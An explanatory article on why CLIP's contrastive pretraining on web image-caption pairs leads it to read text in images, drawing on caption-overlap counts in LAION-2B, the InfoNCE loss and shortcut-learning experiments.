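# Why contrastive image-text pretraining teaches CLIP to read text in images

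## CLIP, web captions and images that contain words

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI announced in January 2021. One network processes images and the other processes text. OpenAI trained them together on pictures from the web and their captions. The trained pair measures how well a sentence fits a picture. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) lists image classification and image search among the uses of CLIP and of SigLIP, a later model of the same type.

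CLIP can also read text in images to some extent, although OpenAI didn't explicitly train it to. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. How it could learn this depends on what the training rewarded and what kinds of captions accompany images on the web.

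### Two encoders and a matching puzzle

One network, the image encoder, processes images, and another, the text encoder, processes captions. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. The text encoder is a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI tried two designs for the image encoder: ResNets, which were standard in computer vision at the time, and Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words.

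Both encoders produce vectors with the same number of entries in a shared space, so an image's embedding can be compared directly with a caption's. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity between an image's embedding and a caption's is called the CLIP score.

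CLIP compares the two encoders' outputs only at this last step. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so its embedding must already contain any information about the picture that might help match it with a caption. If a caption names a camera maker, the image embedding can reflect that name only if the encoder extracted something associated with the name from the pixels.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from publicly available sources. They trained the two encoders on batches of 32,768 pairs. The task in each batch is to match every image to its caption and every caption to its image, and a random guess has a 1 in 32,768 chance of being right.

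The encoders turn every picture and caption in a batch into embeddings, and the training program computes the CLIP score of every possible picture-caption combination. There are a little over a billion combinations, of which 32,768 are true pairs. The program then adjusts the weights of both networks slightly so that the true pairs score higher and the mismatched ones lower. The contrastive loss is the formula that determines how large each adjustment should be. The program then repeats this with the next batch, and a single pass through the 400 million pairs takes about 12,200 batches.

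Before adopting the matching task, OpenAI trained a network to produce the caption from the image. According to *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, that approach was difficult to scale. In small and medium-sized experiments, the matching task was 4 to 10 times more efficient, judged by how well the resulting model classified images. The best model still took two weeks to train on 256 graphics processors.

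Training only checks whether the true image-caption pairs score highest, and leaves open which part of an image should determine the match. OpenAI's intuition was that a model would have to recognise a wide variety of visual concepts and associate them with their names, which is surely right for a great many images. An image embedding that reflects the breed of a dog can earn a high score for the true pair, but so can one that reflects the words on a sign, if the caption mentions those words.

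### Classifying pictures with sentences

Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into categories chosen after training. Suppose someone wants to separate photos of dogs from photos of cats. They write two sentences, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and run both through the text encoder. They then run each photo through the image encoder, compute its CLIP score with each sentence, and give it the label whose sentence scores higher. The procedure is the same for a thousand categories, with one sentence per category, and the text encoder has to process each sentence only once.

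This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no training examples for the task. In effect, the user gives the model its training task again, with a few captions the user has written in place of the 32,768 real ones. The usual template is "A photo of a" followed by the name of the category.

CLIP's answer always comes from the list of sentences it is given, so it can call something an iPod only if one of them mentions iPods. The make-up of the list also affects the result, sometimes drastically. When OpenAI offered a set of race labels together with a few offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", the model assigned about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under to the offensive terms. Adding the category "child" reduced that to about 8.7%. The pictures and the model were the same, which is a reason not to treat a zero-shot label as a full account of what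 the image embedding contains.

A linear probe is a more direct way to find out what CLIP's features contain. Researchers freeze the network, record its activations for a set of labelled images, and fit a simple linear classifier to predict the labels from them. Such a simple classifier can succeed only if the activations already contain the information in an accessible form. OpenAI fitted one to CLIP's features for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, and accuracy on the ImageNet test set rose by almost 10% over the zero-shot method. On seven other datasets, chosen to measure robustness, the same classifier did no better than the zero-shot method on average. A probe can therefore use information that the comparison with sentences leaves unused, but the gain may hold only for images like those it was fitted on.

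### What web captions are for

The captions in web-scale training sets usually come from alt text, the description that a web page's code attaches to an image. For example, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, collected alt text from web images and used an automatic pipeline to filter and rewrite it. In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI describes the training data less specifically, as text paired with images found across the internet, and calls it unfiltered and highly noisy. OpenAI does not specify there how much of the text is alt text and how much is titles or other text.

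People write alt text mainly for accessibility, not to describe pictures scientifically or to produce training data for computer vision. In its *Images Tutorial*, W3C, the consortium that sets technical standards for the web, asks page authors to describe the information or function of an image so that people with disabilities can use it. Google explains in its advice to writers that screen readers speak the description aloud to people who are blind or have low vision, and that descriptive alt text also improves search results for images.

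Site owners also use alt text to help people find their pages through search. Memorial University's *Improve SEO with image alt text* tells the university's web editors that a one-line description helps search engines identify what a photo shows, and that alt text relevant to a page's keywords can raise the page's ranking. It also warns them not to stuff the description with keywords. Shops have an even clearer reason to write alt text, since they want customers who search for a product by name to land on the page that sells it.

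Many captioned images on the web contain words. Embedded text is any text visible in an image's pixels, whether it was photographed on a street sign, printed on a package or added with software. Rendered text is text that researchers draw for an experiment, usually in a known font on a plain background. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examined a large public collection of web images and captions, and found posters, book covers, advertisements, screenshots of television shows and PowerPoint slides among the text-heavy pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

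W3C's *Images of text* states that the text alternative for an image of text must contain the same text as the image. A companion page, W3C's *Images of Text*, gives the example of a banner with the slogan "Your access to the city" in stylised letters with a shadow. The correct alt text is just the slogan, because the lettering and shadow are irrelevant to the reader. Likewise, the correct alt text for the logo of the Web Accessibility Initiative is "Web Accessibility Initiative". A transcribing caption, which is one that repeats at least one word visible in its image, therefore need not be a sign of carelessness or spam. Web authors who follow this guidance will write one whenever an image consists of words.

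Three invented pairs give an idea of the range:

| Image | Caption | What could identify the caption |
|---|---|---|
| The cover of a novel, with a painted lighthouse under the title "The Winter Ferry" | "The Winter Ferry, paperback" | The lettering; the painting gives little clue to the title |
| A camera on a white background, with the maker's name and the model number on its body | The maker's name, the model number and "digital camera" | The shape for "digital camera", the lettering for most of the rest |
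| A dog asleep on a porch | "Our dog asleep on the porch" | The dog and the porch; there is nothing to read |

A model that recognised lighthouses perfectly would still have little to help it match the first pair. In the second, it could recognise a digital camera from the shape, but would then have to choose among all the digital cameras in the batch, some of them almost identical. Only the dog pair fits OpenAI's intuition about training, in which the caption names what the photograph shows and the model learns to connect the two. All three kinds of pair are used in the same matching task, and nothing marks any of them as practice in reading or in recognising animals.

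An older type of image classifier learns from a fixed list of labels, such as the 1,000 categories of the usual ImageNet task. The text in a photograph rarely predicts which label the annotators chose, so learning to tell written words apart would do little to improve the classifier's predictions. OpenAI reports that standard ImageNet models do not learn to read.

### An apple with a label

CLIP reads text in the sense that the embedding its image encoder outputs depends on which word is written in the image, across changes of font, size and position. Optical character recognition (OCR) instead turns the text in an image into a string of characters that a person can copy, search or edit. CLIP's image encoder never outputs such a string, so when OpenAI credits CLIP in its announcement with learning "a capable OCR system", this is true only in a loose sense. Goh and colleagues put "reading"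 in quotation marks.

Goh and colleagues stuck deliberately wrong labels on several everyday objects and had CLIP classify photographs of them. In the best-known demonstration, they put a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" on an apple, leaving the fruit in plain view. CLIP had correctly identified the bare apple, but The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that it classified the labeled apple as an iPod.

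OpenAI named this a typographic attack. Someone places a misleading word in an image, and the model reports what the word names instead of what the image shows. The attack requires only a pen and paper, whereas other ways of fooling image classifiers had usually required a computer to calculate a pattern of pixels or design a sticker. Goh and colleagues remark that a six-year-old could carry it out. An attacker can also add the word with software after taking the photograph. The weakness persisted after the first version of CLIP, and Westerhoff and colleagues published a benchmark in 2026 for measuring it in newer models of the same family.

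One question the apple raises is why a model that nobody trained to read learned to read. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, attributes the strong influence of text on such models to captions that repeat visible words. The alt-text rules make this explanation plausible, since they give us reason to expect captions that transcribe the text in images. But they do not show how common such captions are in the training data, or that a model trained without them would fail to read.

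Learning to read does not by itself explain why CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. A model could in principle read the paper label and still answer "apple", as a person does, treating the label as one more object in the scene. Something in the training, in the way the image encoder compresses a whole scene into one vector, or in the list of candidate sentences must give the word "iPod" more weight than the fruit behind it.

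## How often captions repeat the words in the image

We need to count the captions that repeat text from their images to know whether they are rare or a large part of what models like CLIP learn from. Outsiders can't count them in CLIP's own training set because OpenAI has not released it. Lin and colleagues instead counted them in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images with English captions. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled the collection, and the makers of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, trained models on it.

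### The overlap rate of one caption

The caption overlap rate is the share of a caption's distinct words that also appear as embedded text in its image. Let C be the set of distinct words in the caption, and T the set of distinct words that an OCR program finds in the image. Then

caption overlap rate = |C ∩ T| / |C|

where the numerator is the number of words that the two sets have in common.

Lin and colleagues print the caption "Denver Broncos Carbon Small Over Small Metal Acrylic Cut License Plate Frame". C has eleven members because "Small" occurs twice among the twelve words. The OCR program found two of the eleven, "Denver" and "Broncos", in the image, so the overlap rate is 2/11, or about 18%. The rate for "Flute is my super power Tote Bag" is 5/7, since every word except "Tote" and "Bag" appears on the bag. The rate for "Byron Wheelstand Contest 2017" is 100%.

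Words in the image that the caption leaves out don't affect the rate. A poster with two hundred words scores 100% if all three words of its caption appear on it. Lin and colleagues describe the rate as an intersection over union, in which the poster's other words would lower its score, but their pseudocode divides by the number of words in the caption.

The comparison also ignores word order and meaning. A shared "the" counts as much as a shared surname, and a caption that translates a street sign scores zero. For a single pair, a rate just above zero is therefore weak evidence that the caption's writer copied text from the image. High rates are harder to explain as coincidence, especially when the caption is long.

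### Two billion pairs

Lin and colleagues ran the OCR program DeepSolo over 1,985,284,122 images from LAION-2B. It found text in 1,083,896,427 of them, or 54.6%. In 663,600,432 pairs, the caption shared at least one word with the text in the image. These make up 33.4% of all pairs and about 61% of those whose images contain text.

The introduction to the 2023 preprint gives a much higher figure of over 90% for captions that share a word with their image, but the paper's own counts rule this out. In the version published at ECCV 2024, a computer vision conference, Lin and colleagues changed the figure to over 60% and limited it to images with text. Their conference slides give the 33.4% for the whole collection.

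The average overlap rate is 15.4% over all captions and 28.2% over those whose images contain text. Lin and colleagues describe the first number as the share of caption words that are printed in the images, which is not quite right. Multiplying 28.24% by the 54.6% of images that contain text gives their reported 15.42%, which is the result of calculating each caption's rate separately, counting captions of textless images as zero, and averaging the rates. This method gives a four-word caption the same weight as a forty-word one.

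By the same arithmetic, captions that repeat any words from their image repeat about 46% of their distinct words on average. Lin and colleagues found that a large proportion of these captions share only a few words with the image, but many repeat the image's text almost in full.

All these figures depend on exact matches, and OCR programs make spelling mistakes. If DeepSolo reads "Broncos" as "Bronces", the word isn't counted. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the count with fuzzy matching based on Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. The average overlap rate rose to 30.5% for all captions and 55.8% for those whose images contain text. The paper's prominent claim that about 30% of caption words appear in the images comes from this fuzzy count.

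It is unclear whether the exact-match or fuzzy-match figure is closer to the true rate. Exact matching misses every word that the OCR program, DeepSolo, misspells, while fuzzy matching can count different words with similar spellings, such as "cat" and "car", as matches. The description of the method does not specify how similar two words had to be. The true rate could also lie outside the two figures, because DeepSolo misses some words altogether. It does badly on images with more than a hundred words, though these make up only about 2% of the collection.

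Lin and colleagues divided the collection into 100 groups of similar-looking images and found images with text in every group. They also found that captions are more likely to repeat large lettering than small, as one would expect if people copy titles and brand names but not the small print.

### Five hundred pairs sorted by hand

Word matching can't show whether a model would need the text to find the right caption. If a photo shows a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label and the caption is "vintage wine", the caption repeats a word in the image, but a model could also match the two by recognizing the bottle. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) judged what connected the image to the caption in each of 500 randomly chosen LAION pairs.

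| What connects the image to the caption | Pairs | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, usually because the image link no longer works | 18 | 3.7% |
| What the image shows; it contains no text | 234 | 46.7% |
| What the image shows; it also contains unrelated text, such as a website's name | 49 | 9.8% |
| Both what the image shows and its text | 96 | 19.1% |
| Only the text, as with many book covers | 103 | 20.7% |

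(The published shares differ from the counts by up to a tenth of a percentage point.)

The last two rows add up to 39.8%, somewhat more than the 33.4% of captions in which Lin and colleagues' program found a shared word. Hand sorting would be expected to give a higher figure, since a person can read lettering that an OCR program misses. About half the images in the hand-sorted sample contain text, close to the 54.6% in the full count.

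The 20.7% of pairs in which the text is the only link between the image and its caption matter most for explaining how CLIP learned to read. An automatic count of shared words could not have produced this figure, because someone has to judge that the rest of the image doesn't help.

A sample of 500 pairs is enough for a rough estimate, even for a dataset of two billion. Maini and colleagues calculate that, with random sampling, each share should be within 5 percentage points of the true one at 95% confidence. For the 20.7%, the same formula gives a margin of about 3.6 points, so the true share is probably between 17% and 24%. They also sorted two more samples of 100 pairs and got shares within 2 to 3 points of the first. The margin covers only sampling error, and another group might judge differently which images contain information about their captions.

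Their remaining argument that the sample represents LAION is doubtful. They tested an existing filter that drops a pair when five consecutive characters of the image's text match the caption, and they write that it removed about the same proportion of the sample as of LAION as a whole. But their results show that the filter removed 13.6% of LAION pairs, while the rates they list for the five categories imply that it removed about 35% of the sample. Either the sample had unusually many captions that repeat the image's text, or the filter worked differently at scale. Lin and colleagues' count supports the sample. They found that a third of the captions share a whole word with the image, so a filter that caught every five-character match should remove far more than 13.6% of the collection.

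### A filter that can read

These rates describe the pairs LAION kept after filtering, and the filtering itself affected how common text is among them. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how such datasets are filtered, LAION had 50 billion candidate pairs for LAION-5B, the collection of about five billion pairs that includes LAION-2B. Many candidates of this kind are useless for training. For example, on the home pages of the million most popular websites, 10.9% of the images with alt text had uninformative alt text, such as "blank".

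LAION had 50 billion pairs, too many to check by hand, so it scored each one with OpenAI's CLIP and discarded those below about 0.28. That CLIP had already learned to read from OpenAI's data, so an image whose words appeared in the caption could score high even if the rest of the image had nothing to do with the caption. OpenCLIP was later trained on data selected partly with this filter.

Lin and colleagues tested how much the words shared by an image and its caption contribute to the CLIP score. They inpainted those words in the image, filling the areas with colour from the surrounding pixels, and recomputed the score with the original caption, using OpenAI's model. Inpainting also damages the picture, so for comparison they inpainted images using the outlines of shared words from other images. They did the same for all the text in an image, shared or not.

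| Images | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| With text, unaltered | 0.3358 |
| Shared words painted over | 0.2993 |
| Random area painted over, outlines taken from shared words elsewhere | 0.3341 |
| All text painted over | 0.2974 |
| Random area painted over, outlines taken from all text elsewhere | 0.3260 |
| Without text, unaltered | 0.3223 |

Removing the shared words lowers the mean score by 0.0365, while painting over a random area lowers it by only 0.0017. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a pair needed about 0.28 to get into LAION. The average pair with text in its image cleared this threshold by 0.056, so the drop from removing the shared words is nearly two thirds of that margin.

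Painting over the rest of the text as well lowers the score by only another 0.0019, so nearly all of the effect comes from the words that the caption repeats. With all their text removed, these images also score well below images that never had any. Judging by the random areas, inpainting explains some of this gap, but not most of it. Without its text, such an image often fits its caption poorly, as the book covers in the hand-sorted sample would.

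The effect varies from pair to pair. Removing the text raises some images' scores, because the words had nothing to do with the caption. Lin and colleagues give the example of a bag with "EMILY" written on it.

The test can't show how many pairs got into LAION because of their text, since it included only pairs that had passed LAION's filter. Even without the shared words, the mean score is above 0.28, which suggests that many would have passed anyway. Measuring the effect directly would require the overlap rate among the pairs LAION rejected, but Lin and colleagues examined only those it kept.

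There is some evidence that the selection affected later models. Lin and colleagues rendered single words as images and computed each image's CLIP score with the word itself. OpenCLIP averaged 0.368 and OpenAI's CLIP 0.317. The difference may have other causes, because OpenCLIP had five times as many training pairs and the test words came from the captions of LAION-2B, its own training set. A model trained on 1.28 billion pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for methods of choosing training data, averaged 0.338 without any filtering by CLIP score. Scores from different models are not strictly comparable, but this result makes it unlikely that models need CLIP-filtered data to learn to read.

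Other researchers who filter web data have noticed the same problem. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) notes that when text in an image overlaps with the caption, the CLIP score can be very high even if the text does not reflect what the image means. The paper therefore computes the score on a mirror image. A flipped photo of a dog still shows a dog, but any lettering is reversed, and CLIP reads reversed lettering much less well. Maini and colleagues instead mask the text before computing the score, then filter on the result.

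*DataComp* also relied on CLIP filtering to reduce a pool of 12.8 billion pairs to DataComp-1B, its recommended training set. *HYPE* (2024), which proposes another filtering method, shows pairs from DataComp's smallest pool in order of CLIP score, and images with text become more common as the score rises. This is an impression from examples, not a count, but it agrees with the inpainting results.

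### Collections made in other ways

If filtering with CLIP favours captions that repeat the words in the image, a collection made without it should contain fewer of them. Lin and colleagues checked this with Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a successor to Conceptual Captions built with hand-written rules instead of CLIP. They also examined Multimodal C4 (MMC4), a collection of whole web documents with their images. Its makers used CLIP to match each image to a passage of the surrounding text, and Lin and colleagues treated that passage as the caption.

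| | LAION-2B | CC12M | MMC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1.985 billion | 9.2 million | 527 million |
| Images with embedded text | 54.6% | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Average overlap rate, exact matches, all images | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Same, images with text only | 28.2% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Average overlap rate, fuzzy matches, all images | 30.5% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Same, images with text only | 55.8% | 43.0% | 31.3% |

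The CC12M and MMC4 columns include a correction, because the preprint by Lin and colleagues seems to swap two entries for each collection: the exact rate for images with text and the fuzzy rate for all images. The rate for all images must equal the rate for images with text multiplied by the share of images that contain text. This holds for the LAION-2B numbers as printed, but for the other two collections it holds only after the two entries are switched back.

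CC12M has fewer images with text than LAION-2B, and its captions repeat that text less often. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the absence of CLIP filtering. That explanation fits the inpainting results, but CC12M's rules also differ from LAION's procedure in other ways that could affect how many book covers and posters get through, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of CLIP filtering. Their conclusion that CC12M is not significantly biased towards captions that transcribe text seems too generous. When a CC12M image contains text, on average a sixth of the distinct words in its caption exactly match words in the image. Web captions evidently transcribe text in images even without CLIP filtering, which at most makes such captions more frequent in a dataset.

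The inpainting test on CC12M suggests the same. Painting over the shared words lowered the mean CLIP score of the whole collection from 0.3021 to 0.2892. The drop in LAION-2B was much larger, but it was measured only on images with text, and nearly two thirds of the images in CC12M have none. If the scores of those images stayed the same, the rest must have lost about 0.035 on average, almost as much as in LAION-2B.

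MMC4 has the lowest exact rate of all, even though half of its images contain text. One reason is that its captions are much longer than LAION-2B's, and a longer caption has a lower rate even when it repeats the same words from the image. If a book cover has a five-word title, a caption made up of the title and five other words has a rate of 50%, while a passage of fifty distinct words that includes the title has a rate of 10%. Overlap rates are therefore comparable between collections only when their captions are of similar length. The rate is also low because MMC4's text comes from the body of a page, whose author usually had no reason to describe the image for someone who can't see it.

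There is less evidence for newer collections. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) measures how many images contain text in MC-2B, a set of two billion images from MetaCLIP, which is an open attempt to reconstruct how OpenAI chose CLIP's training data. A small visual question-answering model classified 50.3% of the images as containing readable text, but only 1.3% as charts, tables or documents with readable text. The paper used these classifications to select text-rich images for an experiment and did not aim for an exact count. It also did not compare the text with the captions, so its results don't show how often the captions repeat words in the images.

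This is still the closest we have to an estimate for OpenAI's own data. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, says OpenAI has disclosed that it searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and included up to 20,000 pairs per query, to keep common subjects from crowding out rare ones. MetaCLIP's makers followed a similar procedure, so about half of OpenAI's images may well have contained text too. It is unknown how many of their captions repeat that text. LAION-2B's 33.4% is a poor substitute, because a CLIP model that could already read helped select those pairs, and OpenAI presumably had no such model when it collected the data for the first CLIP.

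## Why the contrastive loss rewards reading

A caption that repeats the words in its image can teach a model to read only if the training task makes those words useful. The argument that CLIP's task does so runs as follows:

1. The contrastive loss falls when an image's embedding carries anything that helps pick its caption out of the batch.
2. For many web images, the written words do this better than anything else in the picture.
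3. An image encoder can extract those words from the pixels.
4. Training therefore builds an encoder that reads.

The claim about the loss follows from its formula, but the claims about web images and encoders need evidence. Even if all of them are true, the conclusion isn't certain, because training does not find every feature that would lower the loss.

### The loss and its gradient

Take a batch of N pairs and write s_ij for the CLIP score of image i with caption j, so that s_ii is the score of a true pair. The training program converts the scores of image i into probabilities that add up to 1:

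p_ij = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

The sum runs over all N captions in the batch. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how much a small difference in score matters. The lower it is, the more the highest-scoring caption dominates. The loss for image i is

L_i = −ln p_ii

This loss is 0 when the model puts all its probability on the right caption, and it rises as that probability falls. The program does the same in the other direction, comparing each caption with all the images, and averages the two losses. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* identifies the formula as the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) popularized in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*.

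Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the loss is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If a model splits its probability equally among three captions, including the correct one, its loss is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If it gives equal probability to every caption in a batch of 32,768, the size OpenAI used, its loss is ln 32,768, or 10.4 nats.

The gradient describes how the loss responds to a small change in each score:

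∂L_i / ∂s_ij = (p_ij − 1[i=j]) / τ

The term 1[i=j] is 1 for the true caption and 0 for the others. Training moves every score against its gradient, so it raises the true caption's score in proportion to (1 − p_ii)/τ and lowers each wrong caption's score in proportion to p_ij/τ. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) points out that the increase equals the sum of the decreases. Most of the total decrease falls on the wrong captions to which the model assigns the highest probabilities.

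The temperature determines how unevenly the loss pushes down the scores of wrong captions. OpenAI started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but not below 0.01. Suppose one wrong caption scores 0.05 lower than another. At a temperature of 0.07, the loss pushes it down about half as hard as the other, and at 0.01, less than 1% as hard. At a low temperature, then, the model learns almost entirely from distinguishing an image's caption from the highest-scoring wrong ones.

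Any feature that raises the true caption's score relative to the others can lower the loss, because neither formula refers to what the image shows. A feature can't help if it doesn't separate the pairs. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) gives the example of a batch whose objects all have the same shape but differ in colour and texture. Shape can't identify the right match, so the encoder has to use other features.

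### Three book covers and a dog

Suppose a batch consists of a photograph of a dog and the covers of three novels. The covers are plain, so they differ only in their titles. Each cover's caption is its title followed by "paperback".

An encoder that recognises book covers but can't read gives each cover the same score, say 0.30, with all three book captions, and perhaps 0.10 with the dog's caption. At a temperature of 0.01, the dog's caption gets almost no probability, and the three book captions get a third each. An encoder that reads the titles scores each cover higher with its own caption than with the other two.

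| What the encoder can do | Probability of the right caption, per cover | Loss per cover (nats) | Average loss over the batch | Gradient for the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nothing apart | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | −75 |
| Recognise book covers | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.82 | −67 |
| Also read titles, with a score gap of 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | −42 |
| Also read titles, with a score gap of 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

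Once the encoder recognises book covers, the dog's loss is close to zero and almost all the remaining loss comes from the covers. A score gap of 0.1 reduces each cover's loss to ln(1 + 2e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.00009.

A gap of only 0.01 already halves the loss, and an encoder wouldn't need to recognise whole words to produce a gap that small. It might start by telling a long title from a short one, or a title beginning with W from one beginning with O. Each small improvement lowers the loss, so the encoder can learn to read gradually.

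The gradient also shows what the image encoder has to aim for. Let x_i be the embedding of image i and y_j the embedding of caption j. If we ignore the step that scales embeddings to the same length, training pushes x_i in the direction

y_i − Σ_j p_ij y_j

which is the embedding of the image's own caption minus the average of all the caption embeddings, weighted by probability. For the encoder that can't read, this is the average of the three book captions. Whatever they have in common, such as the contribution of "paperback", cancels out. What remains is the difference between this title and the other two. The text encoder receives the title as text, so it can tell the three captions apart easily, and its output becomes the target for the image encoder. On a plain cover, only the lettering can tell the image encoder which target is the right one.

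### What reading is worth in a full batch

Maini and colleagues judged text to be the only link between image and caption in 20.7% of their LAION sample. At that rate, a batch of 32,768 pairs would include 6,783 such pairs. Suppose an encoder can separate these from the rest of the batch but can't read, and only reading could tell them apart from each other. Its loss on each pair would be ln 6,783, or 8.8 nats. Perfect reading would remove this loss, which contributes 1.8 nats to the average over the whole batch.

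This figure is a ceiling for those pairs. The true loss must be lower because covers also differ in their pictures, colours and layout, and captions contain matching clues, such as "tote bag" or "poster". A thriller, for example, rarely looks like a cookbook. If these clues sorted the 6,783 pairs into 100 equal groups, each pair would have about 67 rivals instead of 6,782. The loss would then be 4.2 nats per pair, or 0.9 averaged over the batch, which is half the ceiling but still a large amount for training to remove.

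The calculation also leaves out the 19.1% of pairs in which both the text and the rest of the image fit the caption. Reading can help there too, as it does when only a model number distinguishes the almost identical cameras. How much it helps depends on how many similar products are in the same batch. Maini and colleagues leave open whether a model would favour the text or the other visual features in these pairs.

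### Which words pay most

Some words are worth far more than others. Van den Oord and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when exp(s/τ) is proportional to a ratio of probabilities. For CLIP, this is the probability of the caption given the image, divided by the probability of the caption in general. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives the same result in logarithms:

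best score = ln [ p(caption | image) / p(caption) ] + a constant for each image

The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the caption. It is high when the caption is rare in general but likely for the image.

If a word occurs in a tenth of all captions, learning from the image that the caption contains it gives ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of information and narrows the batch to about 3,300 candidates. If a word occurs in one caption per 100,000, learning this gives 11.5 nats and usually leaves only the correct caption. Names, titles and model numbers are often that rare, unlike words for things that many photographs show, such as "dog" or "car". Reading an unusual surname on a book cover can therefore reduce the loss more than recognising the lighthouse painted under it.

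The average of the pointwise values over all pairs is the mutual information I, which measures how much the images and captions reveal about each other. Van den Oord and colleagues prove that

I ≥ ln N − L

where L is the average loss. In the example of the book covers, reading raises the right-hand side from 0.56 to 1.39 nats, which is ln 4, the most that a batch of four can show. With 32,768 pairs the limit is 10.4 nats. A lower loss thus guarantees that the embeddings carry more shared information, but the bound is a poor way to measure how much. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. In their experiments, a modified loss that estimated it more accurately did not produce more useful image features. The explanation of reading doesn't depend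 on an accurate estimate, only on the ratio of probabilities that the loss favours.

The limit affects the kind of reading that training encourages. Once one rare word has singled out the caption, reading the other words in the image can lower the loss very little. Spelling the word exactly also helps little. To match the licence plate frame from LAION, an image embedding has to distinguish "Broncos" from the words in the other 32,767 captions, which are unlikely to include "Bronocs". A rough impression of the word's letters and length may therefore be enough. Word order also matters little, because a batch will seldom contain two captions with the same words in a different order.

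The text encoder limits the reward further. It receives every caption in lower case, so "IPOD" and "iPod" have the same target and training does not reward telling them apart. It splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 49,152, so it can embed words it has never seen. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) reports that CLIP can match pictures of nonsense strings with the same strings as text, although it most likely never saw them in a natural image. The image encoder must therefore have learned more than a list of familiar words, even if the loss requires much less than an accurate transcript.

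### Numbers written on photographs

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024), Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues ran what amounts to a controlled test of captions that transcribe text in the image. They took photographs with five captions each from two standard collections, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. They gave each photograph its own number, unrelated to what the photograph showed, then laid it over the top of the image in handwritten digits and added it to the end of the captions. A photograph of a baseball player, for example, got the number 101992.

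They used the contrastive loss to train a small model, VSE++, from scratch and to fine-tune CLIP. They then tested how well the models could find the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often the right match is among the first 1, 5 or 10 results in each direction, so the maximum is 600.

| Model and collection | Trained and tested without numbers | Trained with numbers, tested without them |
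|---|---|---|
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 |

When the test images and captions also had numbers, both models scored perfectly. VSE++ had learned to match the digits and almost nothing else. CLIP could already match photographs with descriptions, but fine-tuning made it worse at this.

Bleeker and colleagues also put the numbers only on the images or only in the captions. CLIP's score did not change, and that of VSE++ fell slightly at most. The same digits, under the same loss, therefore had a huge effect when the captions repeated them and hardly any when they did not. Bleeker and colleagues also drew the numbers at random from ranges of different sizes. The larger the range, the more the models depended on the numbers, as one would expect if a written mark is more useful when fewer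 other pairs share it. A number that was the same on every photograph had no effect.

In the experiment, every caption contained its image's number, which alone was always enough to identify the pair. Web captions often repeat only part of the text in an image, or none of it, so a model trained on them can't ignore everything else as VSE++ did. The results still confirm that the loss can favour written marks unrelated to the scene.

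### Getting words out of pixels

VSE++ also provides some evidence that an image encoder can learn to read text from the matching task alone. Handwritten digits in a fixed place are much easier to learn than words, though, because there are only ten shapes. On the web, lettering varies in font, size, angle and position.

Several features of CLIP's training made words easier to learn. OpenAI altered the images only by resizing them and cropping them to a random square. It did not use mirroring, which is common in training image models, so the lettering stayed the right way round. A crop can cut off part of a title, but OpenAI made 32 passes through the data, or 12.8 billion image-caption pairs counting repeats, so the encoder was trained on each image with different crops.

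Resolution limits what text the encoder can read. CLIP models commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. A 20-character title that spans the image has about 11 pixels of width per character, which is legible, but a 60-character line has fewer than 4, which is too few to read.

An encoder could also lower the loss by memorising. After 32 passes over the training data, it might recognise a particular cover by its colours and recall its title. But it would have to memorise each cover separately, while reading works for all of them, including covers it has not seen before. With 400 million pairs, OpenAI did not regard overfitting as a major concern. The encoder probably still memorised some famous covers and logos, but that can't explain the results with nonsense strings.

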